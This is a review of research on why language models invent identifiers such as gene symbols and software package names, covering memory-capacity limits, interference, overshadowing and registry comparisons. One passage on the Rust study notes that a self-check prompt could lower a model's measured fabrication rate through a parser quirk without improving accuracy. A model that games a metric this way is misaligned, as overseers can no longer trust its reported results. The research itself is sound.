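Knowing that HGNC:1152 is a valid number is easier than knowing which gene it belongs to. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse this second kind of knowledge. In terms of the botanical garden, suppose each of N beds contains one of K kinds of flower, chosen at random. Training covers M of the beds, and the model has B bits in which to store what grows there. When somebody asks about a random bed, the chance of a wrong answer satisfies

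error ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The second term is missing coverage: for a bed outside the training data, the model can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The first term is compression. Here δ*(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per bed, which is the value D that solves

log2 K − h(D) − D · log2(K − 1) = r

where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D). The error reaches zero when r = log2 K, because that is how many bits it takes to pick one of K answers. With ten kinds of flower, this is 3.32 bits per bed.

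Wang and colleagues work through an example in which a model has 160 bits to store which of ten flowers grows in each of 5,000 beds. If training covers 50 beds, the model has 3.2 bits for each and gets at least 1.1% of them wrong. The minimum error on the trained beds rises to 65% with 500 beds and 79% with 2,000, compared with 90% for guessing. Yet the minimum error over all 5,000 beds falls slightly as training covers more of them, from 89.1% to 87.5% and then 85.5%, because a badly stored fact is a little better than a guess. Training on more beds would therefore look harmful in a test of only the trained beds, but slightly helpful in a test of all 5,000.

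These figures also assume that the model spreads its memory evenly. Wang and colleagues stress that more facts need not hurt a learner that stores selectively. With 160 bits, such a learner could store 48 beds perfectly and ignore the rest. Its overall error would level off as the list grew.

The experiment on real models used adapters trained on invented facts, each pairing a random name with a digit from 0 to 9. An adapter's *rank* sets how many parameters it has. The table gives Qwen3-8B's error rates on the facts it was trained on. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

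| Facts trained on | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Each fact appeared in two sentences that the model read ten times, however many other facts there were, so rarity cannot explain the increase in errors. All possible answers were valid digits, so the errors were essentially substitutions.

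The models did not store facts selectively, and the longer list seems to have displaced facts that the adapter had enough room to hold. After allowing for lucky guesses, the rank-4 model stored roughly 1,780 facts whether it had trained on 2,048 or 8,192, but only about 510 after training on 28,672. At rank 16, the number fell from about 4,700 to 1,200 when the list grew from 8,192 to 28,672 facts.

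However, much of the failure could come from too little training, or from facts disrupting one another, rather than from a lack of memory. The rank-4 adapter has roughly three million parameters, and 1,780 facts at 3.32 bits each come to about 5,900 bits, or 0.002 bits per parameter. Guo and Li's adapters held about a hundred times as much per parameter after 80 rounds of training. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a stand-in for memory and warn that the details of training also affect how much a model can store.

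After training on 8,192 facts, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also gave wrong answers more often when questions were paraphrased (57%) than when they were phrased directly (33%).

### Rules save memory but also use it

Transparent names such as RNF228 should take less memory than opaque codes, because part of each name follows from a rule. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which each independent fact determined the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. With 28,672 questions, the rates were 56.3% and 86.6%.

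Structure delayed the overload less than expected from the number of independent facts. The 28,672 structured questions depended on only 2,868 independent facts, and the model's error rate was only 8.3% on 2,048 unstructured facts. One possible reason is that the model also had to learn how the answers in each group were related.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, study this cost directly. In their theory, rules and arbitrary facts draw on the same memory. If a model must recognise every arbitrary fact, the share of false ones it accepts is at least

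e^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen) / n)

where C is the total memory and n the number of arbitrary facts. C_rule is the memory that the rules take up, and C_gen is memory spent on which examples happened to be in the training data. (The memory here is in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits.) With no rules and no such excess, this is the same limit as Guo and Li's.

They tested the idea on small transformers with invented family-style relations, such as a rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. The training data always included 24,704 arbitrary facts and an equal number of facts that followed from the rules, while the number of rules was 16, 256 or 6,400. They set the acceptance threshold low enough to admit every true fact, then counted the false ones that also passed. At a given model size, more rules generally meant more false facts accepted, and the effect was smaller in larger models. A naming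 convention should therefore help most when a few rules cover many names. A convention with thousands of special cases could leave less memory for names that must be learned one by one.

### How many bits a model can hold

Whether any of this matters for a real registry depends on how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

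Other set-ups give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found 0.78 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that some earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little to reach full capacity. It also found that capacity grew similarly with model size when some facts were much more common than others, as in real text.

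| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences of tokens | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies, 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| Guo and Li | random strings, small models trained from scratch | about 2 |
| Guo and Li | random IDs and ISBNs, adapters only | 0.17 to 0.27 |
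| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |

By these measures, most namespaces would easily fit in a modern model. If one in a thousand plausible Python package names is valid, an exact list of the 928,990 projects on PyPI would take about 11.4 bits per name, or 10.6 million bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, so the list would take up less than a thousandth of its capacity. Pairing each of SNOMED CT's 380,588 codes with its concept would take about 7 million bits. CAS numbers are the exception, because it takes about 28 bits to pick out one of 300 million substances. Storing all the pairings would therefore take over 8 billion bits, and a model might have to be trained on each pairing a thousand times to store it that efficiently.

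So if memory limits a model's knowledge of package names or medical codes, the limit must be its effective memory for them rather than its total capacity. Guo and Li argue that training favours grammar and other common patterns because they reduce the loss most, which leaves only the remaining capacity for arbitrary facts. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) on 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters fabricated details for almost all of them.

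Irrelevant text also reduces effective memory. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. They compare this marker to the name of a website such as Wikipedia, which a model can learn to associate with reliable facts. A name that appears more often gets more bits of memory, so exposure and memory are hard to separate in practice.

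The strongest models no longer seem to lack memory for well-known facts. Calderon and colleagues found that in more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on Wikipedia facts, the model had stored the fact but failed to recall it. Long lists of opaque codes are a harder case because most codes appear in far less text than a Wikipedia fact does.

### Size and occupancy push in opposite directions

The memory needed to store an exact list of valid names depends on the namespace's size and occupancy. In bits, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists. The table gives this figure for botanical gardens whose bed codes follow no pattern.

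| Beds | Plausible codes | Occupancy | Bits for an exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 96 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 78 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 464 |

If the garden has ten times as many beds and occupancy stays at 0.1, the list takes about ten times as much memory, so a model with fixed memory will accept more invalid codes. This supports the hypothesis that larger namespaces cause more fabrication. The list also takes more memory if the number of beds stays at ten but a longer format lowers occupancy. Greater occupancy at a given size therefore makes fabrication easier to avoid, which contradicts the hypothesis about density.

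When a registry grows within a fixed format, its size and density both increase. The garden with 100 possible codes needs more memory as it grows, until half the codes are in use. After that it needs less, because the list of free codes is shorter than the list of used ones. Most registries of free-form names are probably far below the halfway point, so growth should make them harder to store.

A fuller namespace does not make it easier to remember what each name stands for. About three-quarters of the HGNC numbers are in use, so storing a list of the valid ones takes about one bit per gene, but storing which gene each number belongs to takes about 15 bits per gene. A model with five bits of memory per gene, for example, could store every valid number and still give the wrong one for most genes.

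## Do similar names interfere with one another?

The memory calculations so far ignore how similar the names are. If similarity itself causes errors, a model should confuse the gene symbols SMIM10L1 and SMIM10L3 more often than two dissimilar symbols, even if all four appeared equally often in its training data and it has more than enough memory to store them.

### The fan effect

People show this kind of interference. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologist John Anderson had people learn facts that paired a person with a place, such as "the doctor is in the park". They then took longer to judge whether they had learned a pair if its person or place appeared in more of the facts. Psychologists call this delay the *fan effect*, and an item's *fan* is the number of facts it appears in.

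In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with language models. They put 26 pairs of occupations and places in a prompt, asked about one pair, and measured the probability of the answers "present" and "absent". When the pair was not on the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability if the occupation had a higher fan. When the pair was on the list, the fan made no significant difference.

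Another test used lists from ten everyday categories, such as birds. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that a bird was missing from the list if it was typical, like a robin, than if it was unusual, like a penguin. Llama-3 showed a slight effect of this kind, and three older models showed none.

This evidence is weak, because SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so the two models are hardly independent, and Roberts and colleagues leave open whether the shift in probabilities ever leads to a wrong answer. But the pattern may apply to namespaces, since a plausible invented name is also a missing item that fits its category well.

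### Many values for one label

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested a stronger form of interference that psychologists call *proactive interference*, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer information. Their prompts were long streams of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: Basquiat". Each of 46 labels received between 3 and 400 values, in mixed order, and the model had to report each label's last value.

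Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 values per label, while all but one of the models in the next size group had dropped to zero. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values barely helped. Longer values made the task much harder. With 20 values per label, increasing the length of each value from one word to ten reduced every model's accuracy to below 40%.

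More values also mean more text. The shortest streams had 138 entries and the longest 18,400, so length alone might explain the decline. To rule this out, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many of the 46 labels they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time when asked about two labels and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46, so length is not the only cause. However, this test changed how many answers the model had to give, while the number of values competing for each answer stayed the same.

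Accuracy also depended on the order of the updates. When they followed a fixed sequence instead of a random one, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed. The number of competitors therefore does not determine the error rate by itself.

Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma, a company that makes search databases, came closer to isolating similarity in *Context Rot* (2025). They hid a sentence in a long text, added zero, one or four near-miss sentences, and asked language models about the hidden one. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of the near misses gave a college professor's advice instead.

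A single near miss lowered accuracy across the 18 models they tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Four lowered it further, and the damage grew with the length of the text. The near misses were not equally harmful, since two of the four turned up in wrong answers more often than the others. If names behave similarly, counting a name's near neighbours will be a crude measure of interference, because one strong competitor could matter more than several weak ones. (The test used only one such question for each of two topics, so its results may depend on the wording of a few sentences.)

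### Picking one of eight identical requests

Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. A test called MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, better shows progress since then. OpenAI released a public version in April 2025 with *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request, such as "write a poem about tapirs", two, four or eight times. It must then reproduce the poem written for one of those requests, such as the third. The rest of the conversation contains similar material, such as stories about tapirs and poems about frogs.

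*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) explains that an answer on MRCR must begin with a given random string, and a program then measures how closely the rest matches the correct text. A model that reproduces the wrong poem can still earn some credit for overlapping words, so the score is not simply the share of right answers.

Early results were poor. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1's score fell from 80% to around 50% when the conversation filled its context window, the most text it can take in at once. Mai and Attia got only 21% for the same model on shorter conversations, and the best model they tested scored 26%. The number of competing requests may explain part of this gap, because OpenAI's launch chart shows the version with two identical requests, while Mai and Attia's printed example asks for the sixth riddle about cars.

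The table gives more recent scores from the second version of the test, with eight identical requests and conversations of about a million tokens. The first three scores are from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the last two are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Published | Score with eight identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% |
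| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% |

On conversations half as long, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.5%, so at least one model can tell eight near-identical items apart almost perfectly. But eight is still a small number. Wang and Sun tested up to 400 per label, and more than 16,000 packages on PyPI have names that begin with "django-".

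### When a common fact displaces a rare one

In all of these tests, the competing items are in the prompt. When a model answers closed-book, the competing items are in its parameters, and how often each appeared in training matters. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied questions that combine several conditions. They found that a condition common in the training data can dominate a rarer one, so the model answers as if the rarer one were absent. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*.

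Suppose guidebooks mention "the white roses, bed A3" 10,000 times and "the white peonies, bed A7" 100 times. A model that has learned to follow "white" and "bed" with A3 may give A3 for the peonies too. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of error to overgeneralisation, where a model applies a frequent pattern to cases it does not fit.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) puts this in quantitative form. Let P be the popularity of the common fact relative to the rare one, which is 100 in the example. With everything else fixed, the error rate R follows

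R = a + b · log P

where a and b are constants for a given set-up. If R were 10% at P = 1 and 20% at P = 10, it would be 30% at P = 100 (these numbers are made up). The error rate also rises with the logarithm of the length of the knowledge involved and with that of the model's size.

This law and an explanation based on rarity make different predictions. If the guidebooks mentioned both flowers ten times less often, P would still be 100 and the law would predict the same error rate, while rarity would predict more errors. If only the mentions of roses fell, the law would predict fewer errors about peonies, even though the training data mentioned peonies as often as before. The formula does not include the size of the garden, so a small registry with one dominant package among several similar ones could produce more of these errors than a large registry in which similar packages are equally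 well known.

Zhang and colleagues also used the dominant conditions as a warning sign of overshadowing and predicted errors with an F1 score of up to 82%. (F1 combines the share of errors that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.) Changing how the model picks its words, without retraining it, reduced such errors by 11% to 39%, depending on the model and dataset.

### How a model recognises a name

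A model could avoid many of these errors if it could distinguish names it has learned from names it has not. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that models have an internal signal of this kind. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that researchers can interpret. Some components indicated that the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film, and others that it did not.

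When Ferrando and colleagues manipulated these components, they changed whether a chat model declined to answer. Their changes also disrupted a later step, in which parts of the network normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Recognition therefore seems to influence both whether the model attempts an answer and which facts it can use when it does.

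An invented name that closely resembles real ones might set off the "known" signal by mistake. This is an inference, since the finding concerns athletes and films and does not cover near misses. An invented package name such as "django-invoice-export" is made entirely of familiar pieces, and a signal that responds partly to the pieces could fire for the whole name. A misspelling, by contrast, usually breaks a name into unusual tokens. If this is right, models should accept well-formed invented names much more readily than misspelt ones.

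### Planting invented names in the question

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) provide data on both kinds of name in *Refusing the Impossible*. They wrote 270 programming requests that no correct program can satisfy as stated, many because they name something that does not exist. They gave these requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample. A model failed if it wrote code for the non-existent thing, even if it first warned that the thing might not exist.

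Models failed 14% of the time when a request misspelt the name of a real package, and 94% of the time when it gave a correctly spelled name for an npm package that doesn't exist. For ten of the twelve npm requests, at least 16 of the 17 models failed. The models did much better on well-known impossibilities, such as breaking a proven limit on how fast an algorithm can run, which suggests they were not simply reluctant to refuse anything unusual.

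These results fit the idea of a false "known" signal, but there is a simpler explanation for the results on misspelt names. A misspelt name differs from a real one by only one or two characters, and a model that silently uses the real package passes the test. Drawing on a similar real name gives the right answer in these cases, but it can produce a detailed fabrication when the requested name is invented. One request named the non-existent package dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, supplied an installation command and documented three options, path, encoding and debug, which belong to the real and very popular package dotenv. The model seems to have carried over what it knew about dotenv, though one example cannot establish that.

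The failure rates varied a good deal between ecosystems.

| What the request named | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crates | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI modules | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

The acceptance rates do not follow the size of the namespaces. Models accepted invented Rust names more often than invented Python names, although crates.io has fewer than a third as many packages as PyPI. This is weak evidence, because Dasu and colleagues invented the names by hand and used only ten for Rust. Some lists may contain more convincing names than others.

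Larger models were only moderately better at spotting invented names. Across packages and other plausible but non-existent items, the failure rate was 88% for models with up to about 7 billion parameters and 61% for those with at least 80 billion. Size made almost no difference between two versions of gpt-oss, which give the cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe. The version with about 20 billion parameters failed on 79% of these requests and the one with about 120 billion on 80%. MiniMax-M3 did much better than the other large models but still accepted half of the invented npm and Rust names. The study did not include the leading closed models.

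This test, much like the membership tests of Guo and Li, measures whether a model accepts a name, not how often it would invent one. A model might accept dotenv-vault-lite from a user but never write that name unprompted. A user's mention of a package is some evidence that it exists, and the wording of the request affects how strong that evidence seems. Requests that presented the task as routine documentation led to failures 64% of the time, compared with 44% for those that began "Quick question".

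### Does interference produce fabrications?

Most of the errors in these experiments are substitutions. Under light interference, the wrong answers that Wang and Sun recorded tended to be values that had appeared just before the last one. As the number of values grew, the models returned much older values, and then, increasingly, values that had never appeared under that label. These last errors are the closest to fabrication in this test, and they became common only after accuracy had collapsed. In the Chroma test, wrong answers often repeated a near-miss sentence. Overshadowing is also a form of substitution, in which a common fact, usually a real one, replaces a rare one.

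An existence check would miss most such errors. It can also miss an invented name that happens to match a real one. Dasu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package of that name, but it has nothing to do with oscilloscopes.

When parts of names interfere, a model can mix two real names into one that does not exist. In the botanical garden with beds A0 to A9, combining the letter of one bed with the digit of another always gives a real bed, because every bed has the same letter. In the garden with beds A0, B1, C2 and so on to J9, any such mixture of two beds is a fabrication. For example, mixing B1 with C2 gives B2 or C1, and neither exists.

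Both gardens have ten beds and an occupancy of 0.1, so size and occupancy cannot explain the difference. If models mix names in this way, more near neighbours could raise the total number of errors while lowering the share that an existence check catches. Mixed package names would mostly be fabrications, since few of the possible combinations of openings and endings are in use.

### From prompts to trained memory

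Results from prompts may not apply to names that a model learned in training. A model can look back at each item in a prompt, but facts learned in training share many of the same parameters and aren't stored as a list it can reread. A model like GPT-6 Astra that can pick out one of eight identical requests in a prompt can search text well, but it could still confuse eight similar gene symbols when answering from memory.

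The effect of model size suggests that the two kinds of interference differ. Among 30 open models, Wang and Sun found that larger ones resisted interference in the prompt better, while context window length had no measurable effect. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports the opposite for trained knowledge, where larger models overshadowed rare facts more. Its explanation is that whatever helps a model generalise also makes it more likely to overgeneralise. Larger models do not necessarily make more errors overall, since they also know more rare facts.

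Guo and Li's density test, in which errors fell as occupancy rose, comes closest to directly testing crowding in trained memory. But the models only had to recognise valid strings, not match each one to a particular thing, and similar names should cause the most errors in matching. Researchers could test this by training models on which flower grows in each bed of the two ten-bed gardens, mentioning every bed equally often. If similarity between names causes errors by itself, the models should name the wrong bed more often in the garden with beds A0 to A9. If only imbalance matters, as in overshadowing, the models should make equally many errors in both gardens until one bed becomes much better known than its neighbours.

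## Do larger package registries draw more invented package names?

Software packages are a good test of the hypothesis because their registries differ in size and anyone can check whether a package exists. npm, the JavaScript registry, has roughly five times as many names as PyPI, the Python registry, which has about three times as many as crates.io, the Rust registry. If larger registries lead to more fabrication, models should invent JavaScript packages most often and Rust packages least often. The first large study found more invented names in JavaScript than in Python. A later study found the reverse, and small open models invent Rust packages more often than JavaScript or Python ones.

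### JavaScript and Python change places

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. They identified the packages each piece of code needed by searching it for installation commands and by asking the model that wrote it, once with the code and once with the original task. They counted any name missing from the registry's January 2024 list as a fabrication.

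The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. The rate averaged 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript, and all 14 models tested on both languages invented packages more often in JavaScript. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo to 13.8 for the smallest DeepSeek model. At the time, JavaScript's registry, npm, had 5.1 million packages and Python's, PyPI, had 573,000, so this result fits the hypothesis that larger registries draw more invented names.

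In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model fabricated between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names it mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, fabricated 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for an open model this strong. These figures come from the paper's November version, which uses the live registries.

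This time every model invented package names more often for Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than for JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). npm still had about five times as many names as PyPI, and the prompts had not changed, so whatever reversed the order must have outweighed any effect of size.

The newer models may have learned JavaScript packages better, but the two studies also collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models for lists of packages, while Churilov took them from import statements and installation commands. A Python import name can differ from the package's registered name, so Churilov used a table of about 1,157 common import names to avoid counting them as fabrications. Rarer ones can still be miscounted. This error is much less likely in JavaScript, where code normally loads a package by its registered name. Miscounted import names probably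 do not explain the whole gap, because the correction removed only 144 to 207 mentions per model, and there would have to be considerably more uncorrected cases to bring Python down to JavaScript's level.

### The smaller registries do worse

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison for Rust in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, because they tested four registries in the same way. For each registry, they had GPT-4o-mini turn the description of each of the 1,000 most popular packages into a programming task. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters then listed packages that would help with each task. Import names caused less trouble because the models gave lists instead of code.

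The table lists the results of all three studies alongside the registry sizes. The figures for Djire and colleagues are averages over the eight models.

| Registry | Registered names, mid-2026 | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov | Djire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | about 4.2 million | 21.3% | 1.7% to 2.9% | 23% |
| PyPI (Python) | about 857,000 | 15.8% | 4.4% to 6.0% | 22% |
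| crates.io (Rust) | more than 283,000 | not tested | not tested | 38% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | fewer than PyPI | not tested | not tested | 35% |

Only the first study supports the hypothesis. In the third, npm and PyPI are almost level despite the fivefold difference in size, and the two smaller registries have much higher rates. Every one of the eight models did worse on Rust than on Python or JavaScript. The order is the same if each prompt counts equally, which prevents a few very long lists from dominating the average. (When prompts planted invented names, however, Rust had the lowest rate of the four for every model.)

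Krishna and colleagues had already compared Python, JavaScript and Rust in *Importing Phantoms* (2025). Djire and colleagues report that fabrication in that study depended on the language, the model's size and how specific the request was.

Go has no single package registry, and its packages can be hosted on GitHub or on private websites, as Lanyado explains in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. A package's name is usually its web address, so a model has to produce the right host, account and project. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses that models gave for Go packages were invented. The models produced a host where Go packages are often found, but frequently paired it with a project that does not exist there. This fits the idea that fabrication is common when valid names are a tiny share of the plausible ones, though the study did not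 compare Go with a denser namespace.

### What the Rust study counted

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, report a fabrication rate of 22.23% for Rust packages, called crates. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and a parser extracted 48,494 supposed references to crates. Of these, 10,779 were missing from a list that combined crates.io, the built-in crates, the compiler's own crates and known aliases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16.2%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 26.9%.

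Model size made no clear difference. Qwen2.5-Coder's fabrication rate was 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, hardly mattered either. The larger Qwen model's rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% as temperature rose from 0 to 5. Spracklen and colleagues, by contrast, found that at the highest temperatures, open models invented more packages than they named correctly.

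The way the parser works could explain both results. Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47% of the errors were real modules that the models treated as packages. A module is a named part of a crate or of the standard library, which comes with the language. The most frequent was "thread", with 1,086 occurrences. The parser treats whatever comes before a double colon as the name of a crate. A Rust program can load the module std::thread and then correctly write thread::spawn. The parser would still extract "thread" and count it as an invented crate, because the procedure does not check whether the program loaded the module first.

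Five of the ten most frequent names, trefcell, tu32, ttcplistener, thashset and tpoll, look like extraction errors of another kind. Without the first letter, they are the standard Rust types RefCell, u32, TcpListener, HashSet and Poll. Perhaps the code was stored with each tab written as "\t", and the parser took the "t" as part of the name. Other examples, such as httpresponse and servicebuilder, look like the types HttpResponse and ServiceBuilder in lower case. Another, myenum, is probably a type that the program defined.

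The 22.23% therefore includes an unknown amount of correct code and does not belong in the table above. It also provides little evidence that larger models fabricate as often as small ones, since better programming ability would not make a model write correct code such as thread::spawn less often. When Djire and colleagues asked models for lists of Rust packages, the fabrication rate varied with model size. It fell from 63.1% to 33.7% between the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and from 39.9% to 18.5% between the Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion. The two DeepSeek models differed much less, at 49.1% and 44.8%.

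### Other differences between the registries

The amount of training data could explain Rust's high rate. Zheng and colleagues cite figures for The Stack, a large public collection of code, which has about 480 GB of JavaScript, 190 GB of Python and 40 GB of Rust. Dividing these by the registry sizes in the table gives roughly 110 KB per JavaScript package, 220 KB per Python package and 140 KB per Rust package. Python has the most code per package, yet Churilov's models did worse on Python than on JavaScript.

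The total amount of code fits the newer results better than the amount per package. One reason may be that most test questions concern popular packages. A popular package gets plenty of mentions in a large body of code, no matter how many obscure packages share its registry. (These are rough figures, since the collection is older than the registry counts and a gigabyte of code can mention few packages or many.)

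Comparisons within one registry also suggest that exposure matters. Spracklen and colleagues split their Python prompts into topics that were popular in the year before the study and older ones. All 16 models fabricated more often on the recent topics, by about 10% on average. Registry size cannot explain the difference, because both groups of prompts used the same list of packages. Models that named fewer distinct packages also fabricated less. A model that names only a few hundred well-known packages is in effect using a small namespace, even if the registry has millions of names.

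Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues attributed the high JavaScript rate to npm's larger and more fragmented namespace. To explain the opposite result, in which Python had the higher rate, Churilov suggests that Python's mixture of underscores, dots and hyphens gives models more ways to build a plausible wrong name. Neither study tested its explanation.

Choosing packages with the same popularity rank in each registry does not ensure that models know them equally well. The thousandth most popular crate has probably had much less written about it than the thousandth most popular npm package, so Djire and colleagues' Rust prompts probably concern less familiar packages than their JavaScript prompts. The kind of task also affects how often models fabricate names, and the effect varies between models. In Python, 15 of the 16 models tested by Spracklen and colleagues fabricated more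 on Stack Overflow questions than on tasks written by a language model. Churilov reused both sets of prompts and found the opposite for all five newer models.

The detection method can change fabrication rates by more than the gap between two registries. Python's standard-library modules, such as os and math, are not on PyPI because they come with the language. When Djire and colleagues counted standard-library names as fabrications, the rate over all answers rose from 24.7% to 32.3% for Python but only from 38.2% to 40.4% for Ruby, which narrowed the gap between the two languages from 13.5 points to 8.1. Lanyado asked "how to" questions about five programming languages and found rates of 24.2% for GPT-4 and 22.2% for GPT-3.5. Spracklen and colleagues found only 4% to 9% for the same two models.

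The registries differ in both size and exposure, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of either. But the reversal between npm and PyPI and the high rates for Rust and Ruby make it unlikely that size is the main cause.

### Giving models a list of real packages

If models fail on Rust and Ruby because they have learned few of the packages, giving them real package names should help most in those languages. Djire and colleagues tested this with retrieval, in which a program searches the registry and adds the five most relevant packages to the prompt.

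| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% |
| Ruby | 35% | 12% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% |

Retrieval nearly removed the differences between Python, Ruby and Rust, which suggests that most of those differences came from the models' lack of knowledge. In JavaScript, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse. Djire and colleagues say the npm search index or its settings need checking, so it is unclear whether registry size contributed to the JavaScript result.

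Spracklen and colleagues had earlier tried retrieval on two models, using descriptions of 20,000 popular Python packages. It lowered DeepSeek 6.7B's rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 12.2% and CodeLlama 7B's from 26.3% to 13.4%. They also had each model check whether its packages existed and try again if it judged that they did not. This lowered DeepSeek's rate to 13.0% but CodeLlama's only to 25.5%, because CodeLlama accepted nearly every name as valid.

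Further training on valid answers worked best, with fabrication rates of 2.7% and 10.3%, but it damaged the models' programming ability. DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) takes a stricter approach, restricting decoding so that a model can complete only names that exist.

In the Rust study, neither retrieval nor self-checks made much difference.

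| Model | No change | Retrieval | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.9% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| OpenCoder | 19.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that fabricated crates are hard to prevent with prompts alone. Yet if many of the flagged names are modules and types, a list of real crates could hardly have reduced them. The small gain from self-checking may partly reflect how models wrote names, because its prompt told them to write standard-library names in full, as in std::thread, and the parser accepts any reference that begins with "std". A model could therefore have lowered its measured fabrication rate without naming packages more accurately.

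### How close invented names are to real ones

If near neighbours cause fabrication, invented names should often resemble particular real ones. Spracklen and colleagues measured the edit distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package. Zheng and colleagues did the same for Rust after removing the names they classified as modules.

| Edits to the nearest real name | Python | Rust |
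|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% |

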